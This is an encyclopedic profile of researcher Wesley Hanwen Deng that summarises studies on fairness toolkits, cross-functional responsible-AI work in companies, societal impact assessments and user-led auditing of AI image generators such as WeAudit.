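# Wesley Hanwen Deng: research on responsible AI, from fairness toolkits to red-teaming

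## Education, doctorate and research posts

Wesley Hanwen Deng is a computer scientist who studies how people in technology companies look for harms their AI products may cause, and builds tools to help them. Deng is a Senior Researcher in the FATE (Fairness, Accountability, Transparency, and Ethics) group at Microsoft Research in New York City. According to their Microsoft Research staff profile, their current work supports the evaluation of generative AI across the company's products, especially "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks over many steps. Deng earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Their papers deal mostly with fairness toolkits (software libraries that measure how differently a model treats groups of people), the auditing of AI systems by ordinary users, and red-teaming (probing a system with adversarial inputs to bring out harmful behaviour).

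Deng's field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the part of computer science that studies how people use computers and designs software to suit them. An HCI researcher looking at a new formula for measuring unfairness is more likely than a statistician to ask whether an engineer with a deadline can find it, apply it to the right groups and explain the result to a manager.

Deng's research in HCI is on responsible AI, the work of finding, preventing and repairing harms that AI systems do to people. Some of these harms affect how opportunities or resources are distributed, as when a hiring model recommends fewer women. Others involve how a system portrays people, as when an image captioner labels female doctors as nurses. Many companies have published principles against such harms. Deng has mostly studied practitioners, the people who build, test or manage AI products in a company and must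 act on these principles.

### Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon

Deng studied computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and graduated with highest honours and a departmental research honour, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *2024-2025 K&L Gates Presidential Fellows*. On their personal site, Deng also lists research at Berkeley on human-centred AI with Niloufar Salehi and Kimiko Ryokai, and teaching posts in courses from introductory programming to probability and data science.

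Deng began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon's Human-Computer Interaction Institute in September 2021, advised by assistant professors Ken Holstein and Motahhare Eslami. Deng also worked closely with Jason Hong, another member of the institute, who works on usability, privacy and security. Eslami's research aims to hold algorithmic systems to account and give their users more power, according to Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Motahhare Eslami*. Holstein had spent time with companies' product teams and identified many things they lacked.

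### What product teams lacked

The list came from a study that Holstein began as a summer intern at Microsoft Research. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 major companies. They then explored the interview themes with a wider group through an anonymous survey, which received 267 usable responses. They presented the results in 2019 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. When an interviewee asked what "fairness" meant, the team loosely defined it as covering any case in which a system performs differently for different groups in ways that people may consider undesirable.

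In the main interviews, Holstein and colleagues asked practitioners to recall a time when their team had found a fairness problem, and then to imagine returning to that moment with a magical oracle that would answer any question. The researchers wanted to learn what practitioners needed, including things that no existing software could provide.

The answers often did not match what researchers were producing. Most academic work on fairness took the training data as fixed and looked for algorithms to "de-bias" the model. Practitioners tended to start with the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, the most common remedy. Most published auditing methods also assumed that the auditor knows each person's race or gender. Companies often lack this information, and those that sell to American schools are typically not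 allowed to ask for it. Toolkits were starting to appear, but Holstein and colleagues judged that the algorithms available to researchers shaped the early versions more than practitioners' problems did.

Finding the problems was also difficult. About half of the respondents (51%) rated it very or extremely accurate that their teams had discovered serious issues only after release, despite earlier user studies. A software engineer in image classification described the usual method as releasing the model, after which "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online." A chatbot team could bring in only eight or ten test users at a time. A developer of an image captioner knew Beyoncé's face, but nobody on the team knew what the Taiwanese celebrities missing from the data looked like. Only 21% of respondents said that their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority,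 and 36% said it gave fairness none at all.

Holstein and colleagues looked for interviewees on teams that had already had bad press over bias, and asked contacts to pass the invitation on, so they probably reached people who cared about bias more than most. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the industry at large. The main finding is less affected, since obstacles that stop people who care will presumably stop indifferent people too. The wish list is weaker evidence, because it is easy to approve of a tool that does not exist yet. In question after question, between 52% and 71% of those asked rated some proposed aid very useful.

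Deng's doctoral work starts at about this point. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when practitioners who say they want fairness tools get one. Deng was first author, and Holstein was among the co-authors. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which Deng presented at CHI in 2023, examines whether teams that learn of harms from angry customers could involve users earlier and deliberately.

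### Interviews, think-aloud studies and co-design

Readers used to experiments may find these papers' methods informal, so it helps to know what each method can and cannot show.

Most of the interviews are semi-structured, meaning the researcher has a list of topics but can follow up on anything that comes up. The researchers then transcribe the recordings, label individual remarks, and group the labels into increasingly broad themes. Holstein and colleagues analyzed roughly 25 hours of audio this way. Interviews are good for finding reasons and problems that nobody had thought to put in a questionnaire, but they depend on memory and on what employees are willing to tell a stranger about their employer. A survey afterwards gives some idea of how common a theme is, though only among those who choose to answer.

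In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking as they carry out a task. The researcher can see their mistakes, including ones they don't notice and so couldn't report in an interview. Deng and colleagues chose the method for the toolkit paper because the two closest earlier studies had not had practitioners use a toolkit on a real task. The drawback is a small sample. Forty-one practitioners answered the call for the study and eleven completed it, which involved a preparatory programming task of up to an hour followed by an hour-long session. Researchers can learn from eleven people that a certain kind of error happens, and often why, but not how common it is.

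In co-design, the intended users help to design the tool. The evidence is what participants ask for, sketch, change or refuse. Refusals can be the most informative, because they tend to reveal workplace constraints that an outsider would miss. Michael Madaio, later a co-author of Deng's, had worked with colleagues on co-design workshops and interviews to study what hinders fairness work inside organisations. The method's weakness is that people tend to like what they helped to make, so a co-designed tool still needs to be tested with people who did not help design it.

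### Two internships and the move to Microsoft

By Deng's own account, they joined the FATE group in New York as an intern in June 2023, hosted by Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Solon Barocas. Wortman Vaughan had already worked with Holstein, as first co-author on the study of product teams, and Microsoft Research has listed all four of Holstein's Microsoft co-authors as members of FATE. During the internship, Deng studied how researchers in company laboratories think through the possible harms of their own work. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers...* (Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, 2025) presents the results.

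In April 2025, Deng proposed a thesis titled "Understanding and Supporting Responsible AI in Industry Practice". In an American doctorate, a committee approves the dissertation plan at the proposal stage, and the student becomes a candidate. The two verbs in the title describe the papers quite well, since some examine what practitioners do and others offer them tools for doing it. The title also reflects a limit of the work, which is about helping companies build AI more responsibly and mostly does not address whether a given product should exist.

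In June 2025, Deng began a second internship, at Apple. They joined the Responsible AI team, part of the Human-Centered Machine Intelligence group, to explore ways to automate red-teaming of language models at scale while still including people's perspectives. Deng had spoken to Apple researchers in November 2024 about WeAudit, a platform where users and practitioners audit generative AI.

Deng probably defended their dissertation and moved to Microsoft between November 2025 and May 2026. Their site still described them as a doctoral candidate in November 2025, when they gave an invited talk at Johns Hopkins University on auditing and red-teaming in industry. By May 2026, Microsoft Research listed them as a Senior Researcher with a completed doctorate. The dissertation may have a different title from the proposal.

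### Awards and funders

Four of Deng's papers had won prizes by the autumn of 2025. WeAudit won a best-paper award that year at CSCW, a conference on cooperative work and social computing, and the paper with Barocas and Wortman Vaughan received an honourable mention there. Deng was first author of both. Two other papers won best-paper awards in 2024, and Deng was third author of both. One was a critique of red-teaming, presented at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The other was a study of what influences users' detection of algorithmic bias, presented at HCOMP, a conference on human computation. Microsoft Research now credits Deng's doctoral work with four best-paper awards, one more than Deng's site listed in November 2025.

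During the doctorate, Deng led or co-led proposals that brought in over $600,000, according to Carnegie Mellon University. The university's *2025 K&L Gates Presidential Fellowship Recipients Announced* (2025) reports that Deng planned to use the 2024–25 fellowship to develop WeAudit, and that the award goes to at most three doctoral students a year and draws on a $10 million gift. By Deng's account, Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society gave $65,000 in seed money to a proposal on which Deng was a co-investigator. Eslami leads that project, and the team has been working with eBay on quality control for AI-written product descriptions, according to the center's *Supporting Participatory AI Auditing of Generative AI Systems*.

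Other support came from technology companies or bodies close to them. Google Research's *Research Scholar Program recipients* lists Eslami and Holstein as Research Scholars for a project on user-driven auditing of generative AI. Deng contributed to the proposal as a student. The awards are unrestricted gifts of up to $60,000 to the university, according to Siebel School's *Four CS professors named 2024 Google Research Scholars* (2024). IAPP's conference biography, *Wesley Hanwen Deng*, also names the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab as a funder. An IBM vice president was co-director of the lab when it announced more than $930,000 for AI auditing projects (Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab, 2022). The WeAudit team also thanks Amazon, Cisco and the US National Science Foundation.

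Microsoft Research's *AI & Society Fellows* lists Deng as principal investigator of a 2024 fellowship project, with Holstein, Eslami and Hong as collaborators and Barocas, Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach on the company's side. The project answered a call on how to regulate AI given the difficulty of doing responsible AI in practice. Microsoft Research described a significant gap between companies' principles and what frontline staff achieve, and attributed it to immature evaluation methods, practical obstacles such as the lack of demographic data, and too little organisational support. It invited scholars to work out how law could take account of these difficulties, which companies sometimes cite as reasons not to regulate. This is a reasonable question to study, but Microsoft has a stake in the answer because such law would bind it.

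Deng has taken support from firms of the kind they study, and now works for one. IBM and Microsoft also created the two toolkits that Deng tested in 2022, AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn. Researchers whom companies know can get access that others cannot. Holstein and colleagues found that many contacts refused interviews for fear of leaks to the press, and that some distrusted researchers who made their names by criticising products from outside. But the same fears oblige researchers to hide the names of people, teams and firms, so readers cannot check whether a sponsor's staff are among those described. Deng has still criticised the industry, including in the prize-winning paper on red-teaming, whose title raises the question of whether the practice is a "silver bullet or security theater".

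## Fairness toolkits and responsible-AI work inside companies

Fairness toolkits mainly provide metrics, which measure unequal treatment in a model or its data, and mitigation algorithms, which are meant to reduce it. For their 2022 study, Deng and colleagues chose IBM's AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) and Microsoft's Fairlearn, which earlier research had rated among the most useful and best documented. Both are free, and an open-source community now maintains Fairlearn.

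Fairness metrics differ in what they compare. Suppose a school uses a model to decide who gets tutoring. Demographic parity compares the share of girls the model selects with the share of boys. Equal opportunity makes the same comparison, but only among pupils who actually need tutoring. A model can do well on one metric and badly on the other, so whoever picks the metric also decides which kind of inequality matters. AIF360 offered more than 71 metrics at the time of the study.

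Mitigation algorithms work at one of three stages. Some alter the training data, for example by giving more weight to cases from a neglected group. Others change the training itself, so that the model is penalized for unequal results. The rest leave the trained model unchanged and adjust its decisions, perhaps by setting a different cut-off score for each group. AIF360 had nine algorithms across the three stages. IBM advised people to use the toolkit only for allocation or risk-assessment problems with well-defined protected attributes, such as sex.

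### Why deleting the sensitive column fails

Hiding the sensitive attribute from a model can fail to make it fair, as an invented example shows. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness", and it is many people's first idea for making a model fair.

A school has 40 boys and 40 girls who need tutoring. Staff delete the column for sex from the school's data and train a model to find these pupils. Another column records how often teachers have sent each pupil out of class. At this school, struggling boys tend to misbehave and struggling girls tend to go quiet, so that column partly stands in for sex. The model flags 30 of the boys and 15 of the girls, so it misses 25% of the boys and 62.5% of the girls.

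Deleting the column also makes the problem harder to find. Staff can see that the model caught 45 of 80 pupils, but they can't work out the two miss rates without knowing each pupil's sex. If they had kept the column for testing, they could have measured the gap and then looked for better data or lowered the cut-off for girls. A lower cut-off for girls would treat pupils differently by sex, which some parents might consider unfair in itself, and no toolkit can settle that disagreement.

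### What eleven practitioners did

Deng and colleagues set a similar problem, using real data on about 650 pupils in Portuguese secondary schools. Participants had to build a model that would help teachers allocate tutoring. The team avoided better-known datasets to see how people reasoned about unfamiliar data. All eleven practitioners who completed the study had encountered fairness problems at work, but none had used a toolkit. The practitioners spent half an hour exploring the two toolkits, then chose one and tried to write code with it.

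Nine of the eleven participants considered sex a sensitive feature. Seven of those nine tried to make the model fair by dropping or ignoring sensitive features, and none of the seven considered whether another feature might stand in for them. Participants also drew on their own experience when deciding which features were sensitive. One, a former teacher, worried about the columns for parents' jobs, believing that teachers judged pupils by their parents' education.

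The toolkits affected how people defined the problem. Seven participants had started with regression, which predicts a number such as a final grade. Five of them switched to classification, which sorts pupils into categories, once they saw that both toolkits supported it better. The switch matters because a school with ten tutoring places can rank pupils by predicted grade, whereas a yes-or-no model requires someone to choose a cut-off and treats pupils just below it the same as those far below. Only two participants objected to letting the toolkits determine how they framed the problem.

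Most participants copied example code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what their choice of metric or sensitive feature might imply. The hour-long session probably encouraged haste, but participants said they would do the same at work. In the accompanying survey, 14 of 24 respondents agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

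Of the 71 people who started that survey, 56 completed at least one section and 21 reached the end, so the number of respondents varies by question. Of 31 respondents, 5 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, 15 said it had none, and 11 weren't sure. When asked why they might explore a toolkit, 32 of 39 respondents chose learning about fairness concepts and terminology.

Deng and colleagues suggested that toolkits include teaching material, checklists, examples for particular fields and warnings about common mistakes. These are sensible ideas, but a warning only helps someone who has opened the toolkit, and the participants who dropped sex from the data were mostly reasoning from habit before they opened it.

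### Is fairness a technical job?

One objection to toolkits is that they treat an ethical question as a technical task for engineers. A toolkit can help a school check whether a model allocates tutoring evenly, but it can't help much with why there are too few tutors or whether teachers should allocate the tutoring instead of a model. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues warned of a "solutionism trap", the presumption that technology alone can solve such a problem.

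Deng and colleagues share much of this objection and apply it to their own study, acknowledging that the tutoring task left participants little room to ask whether machine learning was appropriate. Part of their solution is still a better toolkit that would prompt developers to ask whether they should build the model at all. Such a prompt might be useful, but an engineer can do little with the answer if a manager has already promised the model to a customer.

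Participants recognized that they needed to work with other people on fairness. Several wanted to talk to education experts or lawyers before building anything, and 21 of 27 survey respondents said they would involve legal and regulatory experts in a fairness issue. Others wanted charts to show managers. Fairness work in a company therefore depends on cooperation between people with very different training, which Deng studied next among toolkit users and their colleagues.

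### Bridging and piggybacking

For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (2023), Deng, Yildirim and colleagues spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies, including data scientists, engineers, product managers and user-experience (UX) practitioners, who study and design how customers interact with a product. The team interviewed 17 people, then held five workshops where participants from different companies compared problems and sketched better ways of working.

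The team used the term "bridging" for helping colleagues in different roles understand one another. A data scientist in healthcare, for instance, worked with UX researchers on a glossary that explained fairness metrics using real situations from the company's service. A product manager used some regular staff meetings to have engineers and product staff evaluate the model's false positives and false negatives together. Without such efforts, engineers tended to look at the model's outputs while UX staff looked at customers' complaints, and neither group could easily use what the other knew.

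"Piggybacking" means attaching fairness work to something the company already requires or respects. One data scientist had written a fairness checklist, which the company rejected several times. The data scientist and their colleagues then got fairness questions added to the privacy assessment that every product team had to complete before a launch. After that, people elsewhere in the company began asking how they could work on fairness too.

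Another way to piggyback was to use engineers' liking for numbers. One product manager, who said engineers "just don't like low scores," began scoring model features from 1 to 10 and gave low marks to those with no fairness analysis.

The participants worried about what they were giving up. One product manager said toolkit scores made it much easier to talk to data scientists, but lost much of the nuance of fairness and were often inaccurate proxies for harm. The data scientist with the privacy form doubted that the arrangement could last. They wanted leaders to fund fairness work properly and someone to examine where privacy and fairness conflict. For example, a team that collects less personal data may be unable to check how its model treats different groups. The tactic also needs a strong existing privacy process, and everyone who described using one worked at a company with at least 25,000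 employees.

The extra work of bridging fell mostly on a few motivated people. An engineer at a small consultancy wrote an introduction to AI fairness in their spare time, and it became standard material for new staff. Deng and colleagues suggest that companies count such work in performance reviews, though they recognise the irony of setting another numerical target for fairness.

### An impact assessment for researchers

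Product teams know roughly what they are building, but researchers in company laboratories often don't know whether anyone will use their work, or for what. For the study that began during the Microsoft internship, Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan interviewed 25 such researchers from 12 companies and worked with them to design the Societal Impact Assessment template, a questionnaire about a project's possible harms. Sixteen people with experience of impact assessments or responsible computing also helped revise it.

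Deng and colleagues identified four factors that influenced whether researchers dealt with possible harms:

- **Relations with product teams.** Many researchers thought their work affected society only once it was in a product, and then felt that the product team should answer for it. Some had no way of finding out whether a product team had adopted their work.
- **A culture of speed and optimism.** A junior researcher working on face-swapping had thought about misuse, especially by users under 18, but kept quiet so as not to spoil a manager's excitement.
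- **Misunderstandings about impact.** All but two participants confused harm to society with research integrity or the protection of people who take part in experiments. Even specialists in responsible AI made this mistake.
- **Too little support.** Teams had formal meetings to think up benefits, while talk of harms came up by chance. Many researchers began their conference impact statements only when the deadline was close.

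The co-design sessions led to ten design considerations. Seven concern the template's content and include letting people answer in any order, encouraging them to return to it as the project changes, and stating that no assessment can foresee everything. The other three concern its place in the company, including who will read it. One expert said that answers at their organisation had improved drastically once researchers knew that managers and some top executives would see them.

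The seventh version of the template has 16 questions. Researchers describe the project and its intended uses, then list who might be affected and how. They consider harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse, and use as intended. In the last part, they identify which risks are most serious and who should address them.

Fifteen research interns at one large American technology company tried this version on their own projects for a week. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it. Fourteen thought it could help them write an impact statement, and twelve said it had convinced or further convinced them to consider the negative effects of their research. One intern had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, but found some unintended consequences while filling in the form and planned to change the design.

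All fifteen participants said they would recommend the template to others, but eight did not agree that they would use it again, partly because of its length. About half also doubted that it suited their field, including an intern in reinforcement-learning theory who found most of the impact questions irrelevant. The template also helped people notice harms more than it helped them plan what to do about them.

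These results reflect the interns' opinions of the template. Deng and colleagues did not analyse the completed forms, to protect unpublished research, and had no comparison group, so the trial can't show that the template leads to better assessments. Interns also risk less than permanent staff when they raise an awkward finding with their manager. The team filled in the template for its own paper and listed some dangers: false confidence, assessments that nobody acts on, and companies using the form for "ethics washing", or looking responsible without changing anything.

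### Stories for people who see no problem

Most of the people in these studies already cared about fairness or were willing to spend time on it. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI is short for "responsible AI"), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied people who did not. Nadia Nahar of Carnegie Mellon led the work, and Deng was the fourth of seven authors.

The team first spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation that had written templates, provided training and coached its data scientists in responsible AI. Few of the data scientists took much notice. When asked about a project's risks, one immediately said there were none. The researchers suspected that familiar news stories about race and gender had led people to think responsible AI was irrelevant to any product where race and gender didn't obviously matter.

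Their remedy was the "sticky story", a short fictional account of harm caused by the practitioner's own system. A language model writes many candidate stories, which are then selected and revised to be surprising, concrete and severe. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs by usage keeps postponing work on a lift that only one disabled employee needs, until the lift breaks down with him inside.

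Nahar and colleagues tested the idea on 29 practitioners, 24 of whom they classed as not already committed to responsible AI. To attract such people, they advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out many who expressed strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant looked for possible harms in their own project, first without stories and then with either sticky stories or plainer ones generated from a single prompt.

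| Average per participant | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm found in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The sticky-story group spent about twice as long on the second task as the other group and found more than four times as many new categories of harm. One participant who did not "really believe in" responsible AI called a story very implausible, but then conceded that a coding model could work less well for code written by people who don't use English.

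This is the strongest test among the studies described here, because it compares two groups and the researchers made a serious effort to find indifferent people, but its measures are rough. Extra minutes may reflect confusion or more reading. A count of categories can't show whether the harms are likely, which matters because the system deliberately picks severe stories. In a separate check, an automated rater judged 89% of sticky stories relevant to the product, against 98% of plain ones. Only nine people answered a follow-up survey two months later. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection, but people with changes to report may have been more likely to reply.

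### What has changed since 2022

Studies in this field usually have small samples. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, published from 2019 to August 2025. The interview studies had 27 participants on average, so a sample of 23 or 25 is typical and one of eleven is low. Only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments, and nine included participants from Asia.

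The review gives some support to the toolkit study, because other teams, before and after 2022, also found that practitioners struggled to tell fairness metrics apart or choose suitable ones. In 2023, for example, Agathe Balayn and colleagues reported that many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding them and used some of the results to argue that a model was fair. This agreement makes it less likely that the toolkit study's findings were a fluke, but self-selection could still have affected the results, since most of these teams also relied on people who were willing to talk about responsible AI. The review is also not independent, since Deng is its first author and all its authors had published studies that met its criteria for inclusion.

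Even with those cautions, practice seems to have changed since 2022. In the earlier studies, many participants had never heard of fairness toolkits. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly met practitioners who use them and adapt them to their own products. Fairness testing used to depend on a worried individual or a public scandal, but more companies now have regular procedures and specialist staff. Some even count documentation towards employees' performance targets. Some of the better evidence comes from interviews with the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, who saw AI ethics being taken more seriously. But we can't tell from interviews how many companies have changed, and Nahar and colleagues watched data scientists ignore a well-staffed programme in 2023.

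Awareness of responsible AI has grown faster than the knowledge needed to practise it. According to Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the papers found that even people with responsible-AI duties often lacked the expertise for them. Generative AI has made this worse. A tutoring model gives each pupil a score or label that a toolkit can compare across groups, but a chatbot can produce an almost unlimited range of answers. Practitioners told researchers that they struggled to define a fair answer, or even to identify which groups it might affect.

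## Auditing of AI systems by their users

An algorithm audit is repeated testing of a system with chosen inputs, to learn how it behaves and whom it may harm. An auditor of an image generator might request "a doctor" thirty times and count how many of the images show women, then do the same with "a nurse". The auditor doesn't need to see the code. In user-engaged auditing, ordinary users, called user auditors, take an active part in the testing, with or without experts.

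Users audit an AI system when they test it, rather than only report a bad output. For example, a customer who reports an offensive picture is giving ordinary feedback, but one who then changes a word in the request, compares the new pictures with the old ones and tries to work out which groups the system treats worse is auditing it. The distinction is unclear in practice, because researchers often count report buttons and paid rating tasks as user auditing too, and some companies call the whole activity red-teaming.

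### Harms that experts miss

The argument for involving users is that they recognise harms from their own lives that experts overlook. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team from Holstein's study that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image captioner. The team learned only after release that the captioner labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Experts can also fail to foresee how people will use a system. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was producing racist and misogynistic messages within 24 hours of its release on Twitter, where users treated it in ways its developers had not expected, and the company had to shut it down.

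Shen, Eslami, Holstein and their co-authors used the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for the ways people detect and investigate harmful behaviour in systems they use day to day. They collected 15 cases. In one, a researcher posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague on Twitter, and the site's automatic cropping showed only the researcher. Other users posted their own test pictures and built on or disputed one another's results. They found a pattern of cropping out Black faces that Twitter's own bias testing had missed.

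In 2021 Twitter held a "bias bounty", a contest for users to find harmful biases in its cropping algorithm. Twitter modeled the contest on bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws.

The 15 cases show that users can find what experts miss, but not how often they do. Shen and colleagues started from well-known cases and searched the news and social media for more, so they were less likely to find audits that failed or reached a wrong conclusion. Several of their "everyday users" were academics or programmers. One was Latanya Sweeney, a professor who found an online advert linking her name with an arrest record. The small-business owners who investigated Yelp's review filter are a better example of what people can do without technical training.

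### Twelve practitioners who had tried it

All four researchers who wrote that paper worked with Deng on a study of user auditing in industry that Deng presented in 2023. They interviewed 12 practitioners from 9 companies, all of whom had already involved users in testing their AI products. Eleven also took part in co-design, sketching the audit report they would like to receive and criticising two possible processes, one led by developers and one led by users.

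The practitioners had three main motives. First, they wanted to understand how users experienced a harm, which the overall scores from fairness toolkits didn't show. Second, they wanted to cover their own blind spots; the toolkit study had also found practitioners wanting outside expertise. One team had invented fictional users to represent people affected by its recommendation system, then realised that white staff were still only imagining what Black artists thought. Third, five of the twelve wanted evidence to persuade colleagues. One said that users' bad experiences moved business owners far more than a data scientist's graphs did. But all twelve said that managers and other colleagues expected clear numbers, which a handful of personal accounts can't provide.

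The practitioners all found it hard to recruit the right people. An image-search team tried to list the relevant combinations of identities, but a member said the demographics "just blew up into a billion different categories." An American company wanted people from Japan and Korea to judge its labels for the sea between the two countries, which disagree over its name, but it had few Asian employees who could help find participants. Six practitioners relied heavily on personal networks or existing relationships with users.

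User auditors also need some guidance, but guidance, including examples, can steer what they look for. Eight practitioners wanted better ways to explain an audit's purpose, while six worried that too much help would make users think like the developers. If a company asks whether an answer is biased against women, people will look for that bias and may overlook problems the company hadn't thought of.

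Other obstacles came from the companies themselves. Six of the twelve practitioners worried about publicity. One had seen users hunt for a model's worst outputs and publicize them on social media instead of reporting them to the team. Managers at that company also feared showing competitors where its models were weak. All twelve practitioners needed demographic information to choose auditors and interpret their reports, but had trouble getting it because of privacy and legal concerns. An open auditing platform would bring further legal risks, for instance if a user uploaded someone else's photograph as a test.

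Like Holstein's interviewees, these practitioners probably cared more about the problem than most of their peers. They all worked in the United States, mostly at large companies, so small firms and companies in other countries may face different obstacles.

### When most people see no harm

Companies that pay people to label data often keep the majority's answer and discard the rest, but in an audit, the one person who disagrees with the others may have found the problem.

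A majority vote can hide a harm that mainly one group recognizes. In an invented example, a company asks 20 people to review a report that a generated picture of a religious festival is harmful. All three reviewers from the community in the picture agree that it is, because it shows a sacred garment as a party costume. Only one of the other 17 agrees. Since just 4 of the 20, or 20%, object, the company dismisses the report. If it had counted the groups separately, it would have seen that 100% of the reviewers from the community objected, compared with about 6% of the others. Three people are too few to represent a community, but a split like this is a good reason to look more closely.

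*Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination* (Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), which won an award at HCOMP, measured how far such judgements differ between real groups. The final sample was 2,179 US adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person saw four sets of image-search results in random order. One showed trees or flowers, and the other three came from searches that earlier researchers had described as biased. Participants rated the harm on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share who chose one of the three "harmful" ratings.

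| Participants | Doctors or professors, all men | Weddings or couples, all heterosexual | Babies or chief executives, all white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginalised gender | 69.1% | 41.6% | 74.5% |
| Other gender | 45.2% | 23.5% | 56.0% |
| Marginalised sexual orientation | 67.1% | 47.2% | 75.9% |
| Other sexual orientation | 56.5% | 27.7% | 61.6% |
| Marginalised race | 54.9% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Other race | 61.6% | 35.2% | 66.2% |

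The result of a majority vote on the doctors and professors would depend on who voted, because most people of marginalised genders saw harm and most others did not. After adjusting for other factors, Kingsley and colleagues found that people of marginalised genders had 1.6 to 1.9 times the odds of giving a more severe rating, and people of marginalised sexual orientations had 1.25 to 1.8 times the odds. People who had experienced more everyday discrimination also gave more severe ratings, but familiarity with algorithms made no significant difference.

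People of marginalised races did not follow this pattern. They were no more likely to give severe ratings, and for the weddings and couples they were slightly less likely. Adjusting for experiences of discrimination could hide part of an effect of race, but their unadjusted percentages of severe ratings were also lower. A company therefore can't assume that adding people from a marginalised group will always make a panel more sensitive to harm.

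The experiment also measured only how people rate examples that researchers had already chosen, not how well they find harms themselves. A more severe rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

### From a suspicion to a report

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to help users find harms and describe them in a way developers could act on. They first watched 11 people, aged 18 to 80, test an image generator. Ten had never used one. Participants often sensed that a picture was wrong but couldn't explain why, and two largely based their tests on the first few examples they saw. The team also interviewed seven practitioners.

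The resulting process has two connected loops, Investigate and Deliberate. In the first, users explore by trying different prompts, inspect the pictures, reflect on whom they might harm, and report what they find. In the second, other people discuss and verify the reports. Reflecting and reporting link the loops because they give others something to discuss, and discussion may give users new prompts to explore.

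One participant from Pakistan entered "Pakistani people" and at first saw nothing wrong with the pictures. WeAudit can show the results of two prompts side by side. When the participant compared the pictures with those for "Indian people", they noticed that the Pakistani set was much worse in quality and reported this as unfair to people like themselves.

In the report form, users describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed. The last answer often clarifies the user's objection, even if the developers would choose another remedy. Users also tag the type of harm and the group affected, and can tick a box if the report concerns their own identity. One practitioner liked the box because it could help a team weigh reports without collecting detailed personal data.

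Reports go to a forum for discussion, and other people verify them by judging whether each report is clear and whether they understand why its author sees harm. This is better than a vote on the harm itself, since people can understand an objection they don't share. A majority can still miss a harm, though. On average, about 80% of the paid verifiers understood the author's reasoning, but in a few cases most of them failed to understand a harm that every member of the research team could see. Deng and colleagues suspect that some of these reports came from groups with few members among the verifiers.

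### What the WeAudit trial found

The main trial involved 45 students at one American university, who audited Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator. The study ran for three weeks, but the set auditing session lasted only 40 minutes. Using the forum afterwards was optional, and 17 students posted 62 comments. The team chose students to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of the tool.

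The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared different prompts. They spent an average of 82.6% of their auditing time on the comparison page, and 31 of the 45 said the form's structure helped them express their thoughts and understand the harms. Four months later, 15 of the 17 who answered a survey said the session had changed their awareness of harm from generative AI.

WeAudit was less successful at widening the search. It showed students which topics others had neglected, and 12 said this encouraged them to explore those topics, but race and gender still made up 69% of the tags for affected groups. Students who opened more of the worked examples filed more reports per prompt, but many of these reports were direct variations on the examples, which supports the practitioners' worry about steering.

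The team then showed the tool and the reports to ten practitioners, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews. The practitioners found the reports useful and could imagine using WeAudit at work. Several particularly valued comments in which other users expressed surprise. One took such comments as a sign of what might cause an outcry on Twitter, and Deng and colleagues point out that this reasoning puts the company's reputation ahead of the people harmed.

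The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show that students found more with WeAudit than they would have with an ordinary image generator. The practitioners were also imagining what they would do with reports about somebody else's system. The team reports no change to any product as a result of the audits.

### Comparing models and adding AI help

Three later papers, all co-authored by Deng, explored other ways to help people audit image generators. WeAudit lets users compare one model's pictures for two prompts, while MIRAGE lets them compare pictures from up to four models for the same prompt. *MIRAGE* (Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a first test of the tool with five people. One participant asked for pictures of an intern working in Pittsburgh and, after seeing one model's pictures, noted only that everyone was outdoors. When pictures from all four models were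 on the screen, the participant noticed that darker-skinned interns wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned ones were dressed for an office.

Kunzler Maldaner, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Twice*, extended the study to 15 people. They report that most participants went from inspecting single pictures to looking for overall patterns, though they identify only four who described this change. Bilingual participants found that English prompts produced more accurate pictures than Portuguese or Chinese ones, a problem that an English-only audit would miss. Everyone saw one model first and four afterwards, so participants may have noticed more later because they had more time and pictures. Kunzler Maldaner and colleagues leave a controlled test to future work.

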